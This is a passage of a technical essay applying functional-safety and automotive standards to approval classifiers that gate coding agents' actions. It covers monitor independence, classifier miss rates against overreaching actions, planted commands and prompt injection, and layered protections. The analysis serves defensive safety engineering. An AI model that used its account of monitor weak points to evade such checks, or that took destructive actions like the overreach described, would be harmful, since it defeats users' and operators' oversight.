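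Class III is therefore the better description, at present, of a gate that judges consent across everything a coding agent might do. The best argument for Class II is that engineers already have methods for measuring error rates and collecting representative data, so they might only need to apply them. That argument is stronger for a narrow gate. If a company listed the commands that can delete production data, stated who may authorise each one and gave the gate that information, it could plausibly collect examples of every scenario. The required risk reduction also matters, since a method that can demonstrate a risk reduction factor of 10 may be unable to demonstrate one of 3,650.

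Attacks make Class II harder to reach. According to TR 5469, following best practice and existing standards is not enough against inputs designed to make a model give wrong answers. TR 5469 adds that protection may be unnecessary where the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. This exception might cover a user who tricks the gate into letting the agent delete the user's own files, but it doesn't cover prompt injection, where an outsider attacks an unwilling victim.

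### The suggested architectures

ISO/IEC recommends designing the whole system to tolerate a failure of the AI, rather than only improving the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises the three designs in TR 5469 as back-up, supervision and redundancy.

In the back-up design, a monitor watches the AI and switches to something simpler, such as a conventional controller or a power shutoff, when it detects danger. An approval classifier is a monitor of this kind, and its back-up is refusing the action. TR 5469 allows the monitor to be an AI model, but the monitor's designers have to justify how independent it is from the system it watches.

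Claude Code uses Claude models for both the agent and, by default, the classifier. If both models learned the same wrong idea of what "clean up" permits, hiding the agent's prose from the classifier would not help. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant models fail differently, including using different teams, labelling rules and training data. The same measures could make a monitor more independent of the agent.

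A monitor also has to act while the system can still reach a safe state. In the earlier example of moving customer records, a gate that first blocks an action after half of the originals are gone has acted too late. The system also cannot rely on low model confidence as a warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

In the supervision design, which engineers sometimes call a safety cage, conventional software limits what the AI may do. If the limits are too simple, the whole system behaves like the limiter and the AI adds little. For example, under a rule against every remote deletion, the AI would be little help with the request to clean up old branches.

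In the redundancy design, several models examine the same case and a voting rule combines their answers. This is most useful when the models make different errors.

TR 5469 also discusses supervisors that approve an AI system's decisions, and warns that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example when the decisions are highly complex. A person can approve the decisions instead, perhaps using a simulation that predicts the outcome of each choice, much like the reports of each command's effects that Wu and colleagues gave their approver. But a person can also add risk. In ISO/IEC's example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't understand why an autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over.

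### Commands whose danger depends on the machine

A monitor's accuracy is limited by the information it receives. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, November 2026) tested this with commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run machines. One command was "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", for a machine with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone reaching in. The same command is safe when the beams are clear but unsafe when something is interrupting them, because the machine must then stay still.

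The researchers built 15 pairs, each with one command and two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the states differed in only one value, such as the level in a tank or whether a door was locked. The pairs covered a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The filling station's rules came from a real controller program, and the researchers wrote the rules for the other two.

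Four openly available language models judged each case with the command alone, then with the safety rules added, then with the machine's state as well. Each model answered every case five times, and its most common answer counted. A pair scored only if the model correctly allowed the command in one state and denied it in the other:

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
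| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the state, the two cases in a pair were identical, so no model could have done reliably well. A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one of the two right, and a model that answers at random gets one right on average. The three pairs solved without the state came from models that happened to answer identical questions differently.

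Accuracy made Mistral Small look much better than Mistral 7B, although neither could distinguish a safe case from an unsafe one when given only the command. Of the 50 cases, 33 were unsafe, so Mistral Small got 33 right by denying everything, while Mistral 7B got 17 right by allowing everything. If 33 cases had been safe instead, Mistral 7B would have scored higher.

Taukoor and colleagues then swapped the two states in each pair, so that the correct answers reversed. Mistral Small followed the change in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, which shows that they were using the values. Llama followed it in only one pair and had denied 94 percent of the cases even with the state, so supplying the information needed for a correct answer did not ensure that a model would use it.

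Rules alone helped when the command contained everything else the model needed. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 commands that asked for values outside the permitted range when it didn't have the rules, and 32 when it did.

Content filters did no better on commands that depended on the machine's state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 such commands. Granite Guardian 3, IBM's filter, flagged 12 of the 28, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. Neither filter received the rules or the state, so its flags couldn't have reflected whether a door was open.

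A short program that applied the rules to the machine state got all 50 cases right. The same rules had determined the correct answers, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, but it does show that the rules and the state were enough to decide every case.

The study is small, the models are far from the strongest available in November 2026, and nobody ran the commands on a machine. The state information was complete, current and clearly labelled, whereas in a real plant a sensor might be faulty, or a door might open between the check and the command. Larger models would probably improve the last column, but no model can recover a value that it isn't given and can't infer from the rest of its input.

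IEC 61508 treats the sensor as part of the safety function. A gate that reads only commands is like a shutdown controller with no pressure gauge. Claude Code's classifier has a similar gap when it judges a job cancellation without information about who owns the job. For a hazard like this, a designer has to list the facts that determine whether to allow the action and make sure the gate gets them from a trustworthy source.

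If engineers can write a rule for the decision and measure every value in it, conventional code can apply the rule, and IEC 61508 already covers such code. A learned classifier is most useful when nobody can write the rule, which is also when a developer has the most trouble meeting the standard.

### The third edition and its companion

IEC's draft third edition brings artificial intelligence into the scope of the standard by technology class. The standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

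Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A vendor could therefore run a Class III classifier on hardware that meets a SIL, but the classifier's decisions would still have no SIL. The draft's scope leaves out Class III software, so it gives developers no basis for claiming compliance, though the draft doesn't expressly forbid such software.

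The third edition is close to publication. The final vote on part 1, which contains the scope, closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed that part as in development afterwards. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval on 1 June. One catalogue gives 7 September 2026 as the publication date of part 1 but marks it "Not Published", so the date was planned. The wording on technology classes comes from the 2025 draft and could change in the published version, although the summary of the final text still lists a clarification about AI among the main changes.

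TS 22440 is further behind. ISO and IEC began it as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they deleted that project and registered part 1, which covers requirements. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, an early stage of a standard, closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published in final form.

According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Developers will have to use part 1 together with an existing functional safety standard.

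If IEC publishes the third edition in early 2027 and TS 22440 comes later, the standard will for a time refer developers of Class II systems to unfinished requirements. The broad gate in the example is a Class III system, so it would remain out of scope even after both documents appeared.

### What European law covers

IEC 61508 is voluntary, but some safety components must also satisfy European Union law. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines a safety component as a physical or digital part, including software, that its maker sells separately to perform a safety function and whose failure endangers people. The machine must also be able to run without the part, or with an ordinary part in its place.

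An outside body must assess a safety component before sale if the component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The regulation applies the same rule to such systems when they are built into a machine. It doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a model that learned its behaviour from data but changes only in updates, not while the machine is running.

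The regulation also requires manufacturers to make certain records possible, including a log of installed safety software versions, kept for five years, and data about the decisions of software-based safety systems, kept for one year. If a gate changes several times a year, such records would help investigators establish which version allowed an action.

The EU's AI Act defines a safety component more broadly, as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function for it, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An approval classifier arguably fits this definition, since it is part of an AI system and protects property.

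The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and not every safety component is high-risk. A safety component is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as certain machines. It can also be high-risk if it is meant to protect critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, electricity or water supplies, or digital infrastructure. The Act's explanatory text gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and excludes components intended only for cybersecurity.

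These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments took up the proposal in 2026.

Neither law's safety-component rules would normally apply to the gate on a coding agent that deletes branches or edits a company's website, because no machine is involved and an ordinary code repository is not critical infrastructure. This could change if the company gave the same agent access to a factory's controllers or a power grid's control software and relied on the gate to stop commands that could hurt someone. The company would then have to assess the gate for that use, even if the vendor had sold the gate as a convenience for programmers.

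## How automotive safety standards treat machine learning

Cars already use learned detectors to trigger protective actions, so standards committees for road vehicles have had to deal with detectors that work as designed and still make mistakes. Automatic emergency braking is the closest automotive equivalent of an approval classifier. If a model detects from camera images or radar echoes that the car is about to hit something, the system brakes without waiting for the driver. It can miss a pedestrian or brake for nothing, just as an approval classifier can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

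ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current ISO 21448, uses three thresholds to describe the decision to brake. The car brakes only if the probability that an object exists is high enough, the probability of hitting it is high enough, and the time left before a collision is short enough. Raising either probability threshold reduces false braking but makes the car fail to brake for more real obstacles.

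False braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time and people inside the vehicle can be hurt. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) studies city buses, where needless braking is harsh on passengers. Regulators therefore check for both missed and false braking. The Indian standard *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (AISC, 2026) includes scenarios with cars and pedestrians ahead, as well as an annex of false-reaction scenarios.

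### Grading the consequences of a fault

Under ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from 1 for light injuries to 3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from 1 for very rare driving situations to 4 for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from 1, if at least 99 percent of people could avoid the harm, to 3, if fewer than 90 percent could.

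Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ISO sets the levels out in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. For emergency braking, an engineer might arrive at these ratings:

| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
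| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full braking for no reason, with a car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same, with braking force limited | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| No braking when a pedestrian steps out, with an attentive driver | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| The same, with nobody driving | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

A higher level means stricter development rules and a lower permitted rate of random hardware failures. For ASIL D, the rate must be below one failure per 100 million hours.

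The controllability rating, which has no equivalent in the SIL calculations, is useful for assessing agents. A person's presence doesn't necessarily make an event controllable. For example, a user watching an agent delete a production database can't intervene if the command finishes within a second.

Engineers can also split a strict requirement between independent parts, which is called decomposition. Two parts at ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement, provided that each could meet the requirement alone and no single cause would make both fail. To prevent false braking, a designer might require the camera and the radar to agree before the car brakes. This makes missed pedestrians more likely, because the car will not brake if either sensor fails to detect the pedestrian.

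Claude Code's two-step gate has a similar design, but it would not qualify as a decomposition, because both steps run on the same model and read the same material.

### A detector with nothing broken

Suppose a car's camera and processor work and its code matches the specification, but the trained model fails to recognise a pedestrian crouching to tie a shoelace. Nothing has malfunctioned, whereas ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions. It assumes that the function is safe when it works as intended, as ISO 21448 explains (ISO, 2022).

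ISO 21448 covers the remaining hazards. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, often shortened to SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. It does harm only when a triggering condition, some particular feature of the situation, activates it. The terms fit a gate well:

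| Term | Emergency braking | Approval classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficiency of specification | Nobody specified what to do about an uncommon road sign | Nobody stated whose files the agent may delete |
| Performance insufficiency | The model sometimes takes a sign for a car | The model sometimes takes a vague phrase for consent |
| Triggering condition | A particular sign beside a motorway | "Clean up the PR" earlier in the conversation |
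| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes for no reason | The gate allows a force-push |

ISO accepts that engineers could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but the remedies are different. When a model confuses a sign with a car, inspecting the code won't reveal why, so engineers have to search for the conditions that trigger the error, change the function or restrict its use, and collect evidence about the errors they haven't found.

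ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city is misusing it directly, even if the car could have prevented this. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car is misusing it indirectly, because nobody is left to correct its mistakes. ISO notes that misuse can come from overconfidence in the system. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but a company following ISO 21448 would also have to plan for users who leave auto mode on for those changes. A warning in the documentation might not be enough, since a carmaker that foresees drivers falling asleep may need a camera to monitor them.

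### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: keep it as large as possible | Area 2: fix the function, restrict it, or show that the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: search for these scenarios and estimate the remaining risk |

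In the 2019 document, ISO works through the process for a radar-based braking system. The system might mistake radar echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans for obstacles, and needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. The engineers first limit the strength or duration of the braking, so that a mistake does less damage. They then test the known triggers on a track, in simulation and on long drives. They eliminate every known trigger except a moving drink can, which they accept because one rarely rolls in front of a car. Further driving on ordinary roads provides statistical evidence about triggers nobody has thought of.

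An approval classifier's confusion about consent belongs in Area 2, because Anthropic knows the triggering condition. Rewording the instructions didn't help, so under ISO's process Anthropic must either restrict the classifier's use in that condition or show that the condition is rare enough to accept. The drink can example is a weak precedent for accepting it, because vague requests are common.

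Even with a low average failure rate, a braking system fails ISO's test if any scenario is systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. For example, if a structure always makes the vehicle brake too hard, a driver who passes it every morning faces a higher risk than the fleet's average. The same reasoning would rule out a gate that has a good average but nearly always misses dangerous actions for users who write "just sort it out".

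### From accident statistics to a test distance

ISO 21448 separates an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is reasonable, from a validation target, which is the test result that would show the system meets it. The earlier document has a worked method for false braking that turns one into the other. For each range of speeds, the distance to test is:

*D* = *P* × *C* × *N* × *K* / *A*

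*N* is the number of cars on the road, *K* is the distance each travels in a year, and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions a year, so *NK*/*A* is the average distance between collisions. *P* is the chance that a needless braking event causes a collision, and *C* is a safety margin.

To estimate *P*, engineers simulate two cars travelling at the same speed and make the one in front brake. They vary the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time, then count the collisions. In ISO's example, the system works between 5 and 80 kilometres an hour, brakes at up to 0.9 *g* and can cut the speed by at most 50 kilometres an hour. These limits affect *P*, so a system that brakes more gently needs less testing.

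Suppose 10 million cars each travel 12,000 kilometres in a year and have 60,000 rear-end collisions in total, or one every 2 million kilometres. If a tenth of needless braking events cause a collision and *C* is 1, the system may brake needlessly once every 200,000 kilometres. False braking at that rate would double the number of rear-end collisions unless the system also prevented some, which is a good reason to choose a larger *C*.

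Driving 200,000 kilometres without a needless braking event gives only 63 percent confidence that the system meets this target. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence requires 600,000 kilometres without one. ISO allows simulation and experience with similar systems to replace some of the driving.

The test also has to include the right mix of conditions. ISO's sample plan assigns 15 percent of the driving to dusk, 5 percent to snow and 40 percent to speeds above 40 kilometres an hour. If these shares are independent, a 600,000-kilometre test contains about 1,800 kilometres of faster driving in snow at dusk. A trigger that makes the car brake once every 5,000 kilometres in those conditions has about a 70 percent chance of never appearing in the test, but a commuter in a snowy region might encounter it every winter.

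Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, also require that validation of emergency braking systems accurately separate false interventions from justified ones. This is difficult because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Reviewers have the same problem when they judge whether a gate was right to block an agent's action.

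The method can set a limit on harmful false blocks. The example company has about 40 false blocks a day. If one in 1,000 damages data by interrupting a job, the company has one such accident every 25 days. To reduce this to one a year, it would need fewer than three false blocks a day, a false-block rate of about 0.027 percent. It could instead make its jobs safe to interrupt, much as the carmaker limits the braking force.

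ISO's worked example for emergency braking sets no target for missed obstacles. The driver can still brake, so a car whose system misses a pedestrian is usually no more dangerous than a car without the system. The driver remains the fallback at the lower levels of driving automation, but a level 4 system has to handle its own failures. An agent that runs while its user is away is closer to level 4, so its gate's misses matter at least as much as its false blocks. A target set for emergency braking can't simply be reused for such an agent.

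### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI. It covers AI that performs a function and AI that acts as a safety mechanism, which is the gate's role. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle do the hazard analysis, and the AI developers start from the safety requirements it assigns to them.

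They then have to turn those requirements into ones they can test a model against. For emergency braking, "do not hit pedestrians" might become a list of distances, speeds and lighting conditions, with a permitted miss rate for each. ISO deals separately with defining the range of inputs, limiting wrong outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. It also classifies errors by their effect on safety, because not every wrong output matters. A camera that takes 20 images a second gives the detector 40 chances to recognise a pedestrian two seconds away. Missing one image is harmless if the detector gets the next one right, although a pedestrian in dark clothes may be hard to recognise in all 40. A gate usually has only one chance to stop a command, so almost every dangerous action it misses affects safety.

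ISO gives data a life cycle like that of software, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Anthropic's set of 52 real dangerous actions consists of cases that its employees happened to notice. Under ISO's approach, Anthropic would first have specified which kinds of overreach the set must contain and how many of each.

ISO adapts the redundancy designs in TR 5469 to cars. After release, developers have to collect data from the field, assess any new risk and decide on countermeasures. A retrained model goes through validation and approval again before it returns to the road, and developers periodically re-examine the argument that the system is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI also update their gates in response to errors, but nobody outside either company has to approve the new version.

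ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal error rate for models. ISO concludes that it can't set detailed requirements for every product or process because uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Developers must build an assurance argument for their own project. This approach accommodates a gate more easily than IEC 61508's lists of techniques do, but it leaves the developer and the assessor to decide the hardest question, which is how much evidence is enough.

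### Claims about the whole vehicle

A car's safety depends on its brakes, driver and maintenance as well as its detector. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires the maker of an autonomous vehicle to present a safety case covering all of these, including any machine learning. It lists the topics and common mistakes that the safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires measurements during use to test whether each claim still holds. For example, if a safety case relies on at most one needless braking event every 200,000 kilometres and the fleet records one every 50,000, the claim has failed even if nobody was hurt.

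ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of automated vehicles as a whole. One annex applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 exempts vehicles already in use or development when ISO published it.

The United Nations has adopted a similar approach in law. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring it in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single numerical threshold. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation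 and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) puts the rules' lower limit at level 3, where the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The rules therefore don't cover emergency braking in an ordinary car.

The UN's comparison with a competent driver is stricter than Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with the average user. Anthropic's approach resembles a French risk principle, cited by ISO, that requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as existing ones. A gate can easily meet that requirement when the existing system is a tired user clicking through prompts. The UN's approach would compare the gate with a careful reviewer who has time to read each command and check what it affects.

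The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, No. 185, on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. In September, the responsible working party was still reviewing the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs.

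ISO is also revising all four of its documents. It marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, and began drafting a second edition of ISO 21448 in July. A third edition of ISO 26262 is in development. Its part on production and operation was still a working draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* puts the edition's publication in 2027 at the earliest.

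### Where the agent's domain ends

All of these methods depend on knowing where and how the system will operate. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The braking system in ISO's example doesn't operate above 80 kilometres an hour, so its engineers don't have to test it at 120. The domain also makes exposure measurable, because governments count cars, collisions and kilometres driven, and meteorologists record snow.

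ISO is extending ISO 21448's approach to excavators and similar vehicles in *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*. On a building site, as on a road, engineers can describe the machine's movements and what might be in its way. But a coding agent with command-line access can write and run new programs, so nobody can list everything it might do. No government counts agents' actions or the harm they cause. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls is a start, but it comes from one vendor. And while a software update to a car doesn't change how often it snows, a new version of an agent could change which actions it proposes.

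Cars also face fewer adversaries than AI agents do. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's security. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 does include one case of deception. Some towns paint a picture of a child on the road to make drivers slow down, and the picture can also make a car that relies on a camera brake. Radar, or software that tracks how the image changes as the car approaches, can reveal that the child is flat. The painter meant to fool human drivers and doesn't change the picture once cars can recognize it, but someone who writes prompt injections targets the agent and can keep changing the text until it works.

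To address accidental harm, a company could restrict its agent to certain repositories, certain tools, and requests that state their limits. Stating the limits sharply reduced misses in tests by Yang and colleagues, so the choice of domain can matter more than the choice of model. The company could then collect test cases for each kind of request and measure how often each kind occurs.

The system would also have to detect when it was leaving this domain. A car can compare its speed with 80 kilometres an hour, but deciding whether a request states its limits clearly enough requires another judgement about language, which a model can get wrong. Restrictions on repositories and tools are easier to enforce because ordinary software can check them before the classifier runs.

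## Combining the classifier with fixed rules and containment

The example company needs a risk reduction factor of 3,650, but its classifier provides only about 9. Plant engineers often find that one device isn't reliable enough, so they add layers of protection until the combined system is.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis deals with one accident scenario at a time. Engineers estimate how often the initiating event happens, list the layers that could each stop it from becoming an accident, and multiply the frequency by each layer's probability of failure. Suppose the pump that pushes liquid through the tubes of an industrial heater fails once in 10 years. Without flow, the tubes can overheat and burst. If the operator's response to an alarm fails one time in 10 and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, a tube bursts once in 10,000 years.

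The multiplication is valid only if the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, lists independence first among seven core attributes of a protection layer. In a presentation on the method, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2016), does not count an operator as protection if they rely on the control system's own sensor or have other demands on their time. By that standard, a user who approves an agent's commands between other tasks would probably not count either.

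The process-industry standard also limits how much risk reduction engineers can claim for a plant's ordinary control system. According to IEC (2003), the risk reduction factor of a control system that doesn't conform to IEC 61511 or IEC 61508 "shall be below 10". Engineers who want to claim more must design the system to the safety standard. Kenexis, a consultancy whose president helps to develop the standard, says the 2016 edition allows a factor of up to and including 10.

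This limit applies to plant control systems, not to classifiers, but the reasoning carries over. Equipment developed without a safety standard's precautions earns little credit, however well it does in tests:

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Implied factor | Credit under a limit of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real overreaching actions, March 2026 | 17% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Planted commands | 11% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
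| Apollo Research's attacks, after the update | 7% | 14 | 10 |

The limit makes little difference to current classifiers, but it would matter a lot for better ones. A vendor that cut its classifier's miss rate to 1 percent could still claim only a factor of 10, and the example company would still need a factor of 365 from elsewhere.

The 2016 edition also limits how many protective layers engineers may count when those layers run through the same control system. They may count only one if a fault in that system starts the accident, and two if something else does. In Kenexis's heater example, when a control fault cuts the flow, engineers may count either the operator's alarm or an automatic function that turns the flame down, but not both. When the pump fails by itself, they may count both. Two layers that share only a processor can reach a combined factor of 100 but not 1,000, because the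 processor's own failures set a limit. A standby processor doesn't remove the limit, since it shares components and software with the main one.

By analogy, if a Claude model proposes a deletion, a second look by the same agent and a check by a classifier built on another Claude model would together count as one layer.

### When two classifiers miss the same actions

Suppose the company adds a second classifier, built on a related model, and blocks an action if either one flags it. Each classifier misses 11 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1.2 percent of dangerous actions, or about 1 in 83.

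Now suppose that half of each classifier's misses come from mistaking a vague phrase for consent, and that related models make this mistake on the same requests. Both then miss those 5.5 percent of dangerous actions every time. Even if the rest of their misses are independent, the combined factor is only 17:

| Classifiers | Factor if all misses are independent | Factor if half of the misses have a shared cause |
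| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9 | 9 |
| Two | 83 | 17 |
| Three | 751 | 18 |

Adding more classifiers could not raise the last column above 18.2, which is one divided by 5.5 percent. It would keep increasing false blocks, because each new classifier blocks some harmless actions that the others would allow.

The one-half is an assumption, which a company could replace with a measurement by running both classifiers on the same dangerous actions and counting how many both miss. Even a very different reviewer, such as a human, may miss the same actions as the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed than the ones it caught.

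IEC 61511 requires engineers to check for such overlaps across all the layers. They must consider whether the layers are independent, how much they differ, how far apart they are and what could disable several at once. IEC's example is a process fluid that plugs both the relief valves and the shutdown system's sensors. Similarly, a single conversation could mislead two classifiers.

### Layers that guard different things

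*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs three separate checks because the information they require becomes available at different times. Its example is a care-home robot visiting several residents. Before the robot moves, a user layer checks its plan against instructions and policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. An operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the robot's movements, and stops it when someone steps into the corridor.

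For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues assign the layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, based loosely on published results for similar components. All three layers must succeed for the visit to be safe, because the rest-hours check can't prevent a collision. In layer-of-protection analysis, by contrast, any one layer can prevent the accident. With independent failures, the same three numbers give very different results:

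| What safety requires | Calculation | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three layers succeed | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 21% |
| At least one layer succeeds | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 | 0.04% |

Dependence between failures also matters much more in the second row, where one success is enough. There, complete overlap raises the chance of harm from 0.04 to 5 percent, a factor of 125. If all three must succeed, the chance of harm is between 10 and 23 percent, however the failures overlap. The 23 percent corresponds to the guaranteed minimum chance of safety, 0.770, that Bensalem and colleagues calculate.

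Bensalem and colleagues get a better figure, 0.857, by assuming that the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. The later layers then succeed with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 on the plans that remain. Earlier filtering could also lower the later layers' success rates, if it removes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones. Each layer's success rate therefore has to be measured on the cases that reach it.

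The company needs both calculations for an agent. For each kind of harm, it has to count only the layers that could stop or undo that harm. A backup can undo a deletion but not a leak, so its risk reduction factor for leaks is 1. A network limit can stop a leak but not a deletion inside the company's own database.

### What a fixed rule can guarantee

A fixed rule can do something that no classifier can, which is to rule out a precisely defined action. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray proves which policies a deterministic gate can enforce. Enforcement here means that the gate never lets a violation through and never interferes with an agent that complies. A gate can enforce a policy under exactly two conditions:

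- Every violation becomes definite at some particular action, after which nothing can put it right.
- The gate's code can work out, from the actions already taken and the one proposed, whether the resulting history is still permitted.

The gate then blocks any action that would turn a permitted history into a forbidden one.

A spending cap meets both conditions. Suppose an agent may pay each supplier at most $500 a day. The code keeps a running total for each supplier and takes the date from a clock that the agent can't change. If the agent has already paid a supplier $450, the gate allows a payment of $50 but blocks one of $60. Text in a web page or a user's message can't change this calculation.

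A rule that the agent must eventually send a confirmation after every payment fails the first condition, because no particular action breaks it. However long the agent has waited, it could still send the confirmation. The gate can't reverse the payment if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment in advance would obstruct an agent that would have confirmed it.

Ray's other example is a policy against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a message contains personal data depends on what the message means. The theorem applies if that decision is always correct. In practice a classifier makes it, and the policy fails whenever the classifier is wrong. Code can search for card numbers and dates of birth, but this enforces a narrower policy and would miss a sentence about a neighbour's illness. The company could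 instead forbid all email to addresses outside the list, which code can guarantee, but this would also stop many harmless messages.

The guarantee covers only the rule as written. The spending cap doesn't stop a $400 payment to a fraudster, or a $500 payment to each of 20 fraudsters. The guarantee also assumes that the code is correct and that every payment passes through it.

### How much of a policy code can check

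In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured the number of real requirements that fixed rules could enforce. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that most state no checkable requirements. They then analysed policies for three agents with narrow jobs: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. A language model had written most of the medical policy, because that benchmark did not include one.

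Fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent. The share was highest for the car assistant (17 of 18) and lowest for medical records (34 of 57). About 95 percent of the enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed code that tracks the order of actions or the movement of information.

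Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without these checks. In both cases, the agents' instructions included the full policy:

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
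| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, there were no violations, by construction. The agents also completed more tasks, although the increase was statistically significant only for the car and medical agents. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a specific reason helps the agent find a permitted way to finish. Without the checks, the medical agent broke its rules in 62 percent of tasks when simulated users tried to make it do so.

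These results don't carry over directly to a programming agent. Every benchmark with checkable rules for the whole agent covered a narrow job with a fixed set of tools, whereas an agent with command-line access can do almost anything. Some of the requirements that code couldn't enforce also call for the kind of judgement that approval classifiers are meant to make. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires deciding what counts as asking.

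The 74 percent is also a share of written requirements, not of dangerous actions. Even if rules did stop 74 percent of dangerous actions, their risk reduction factor would be only about 4, so rules are most valuable for the hazards they cover completely.

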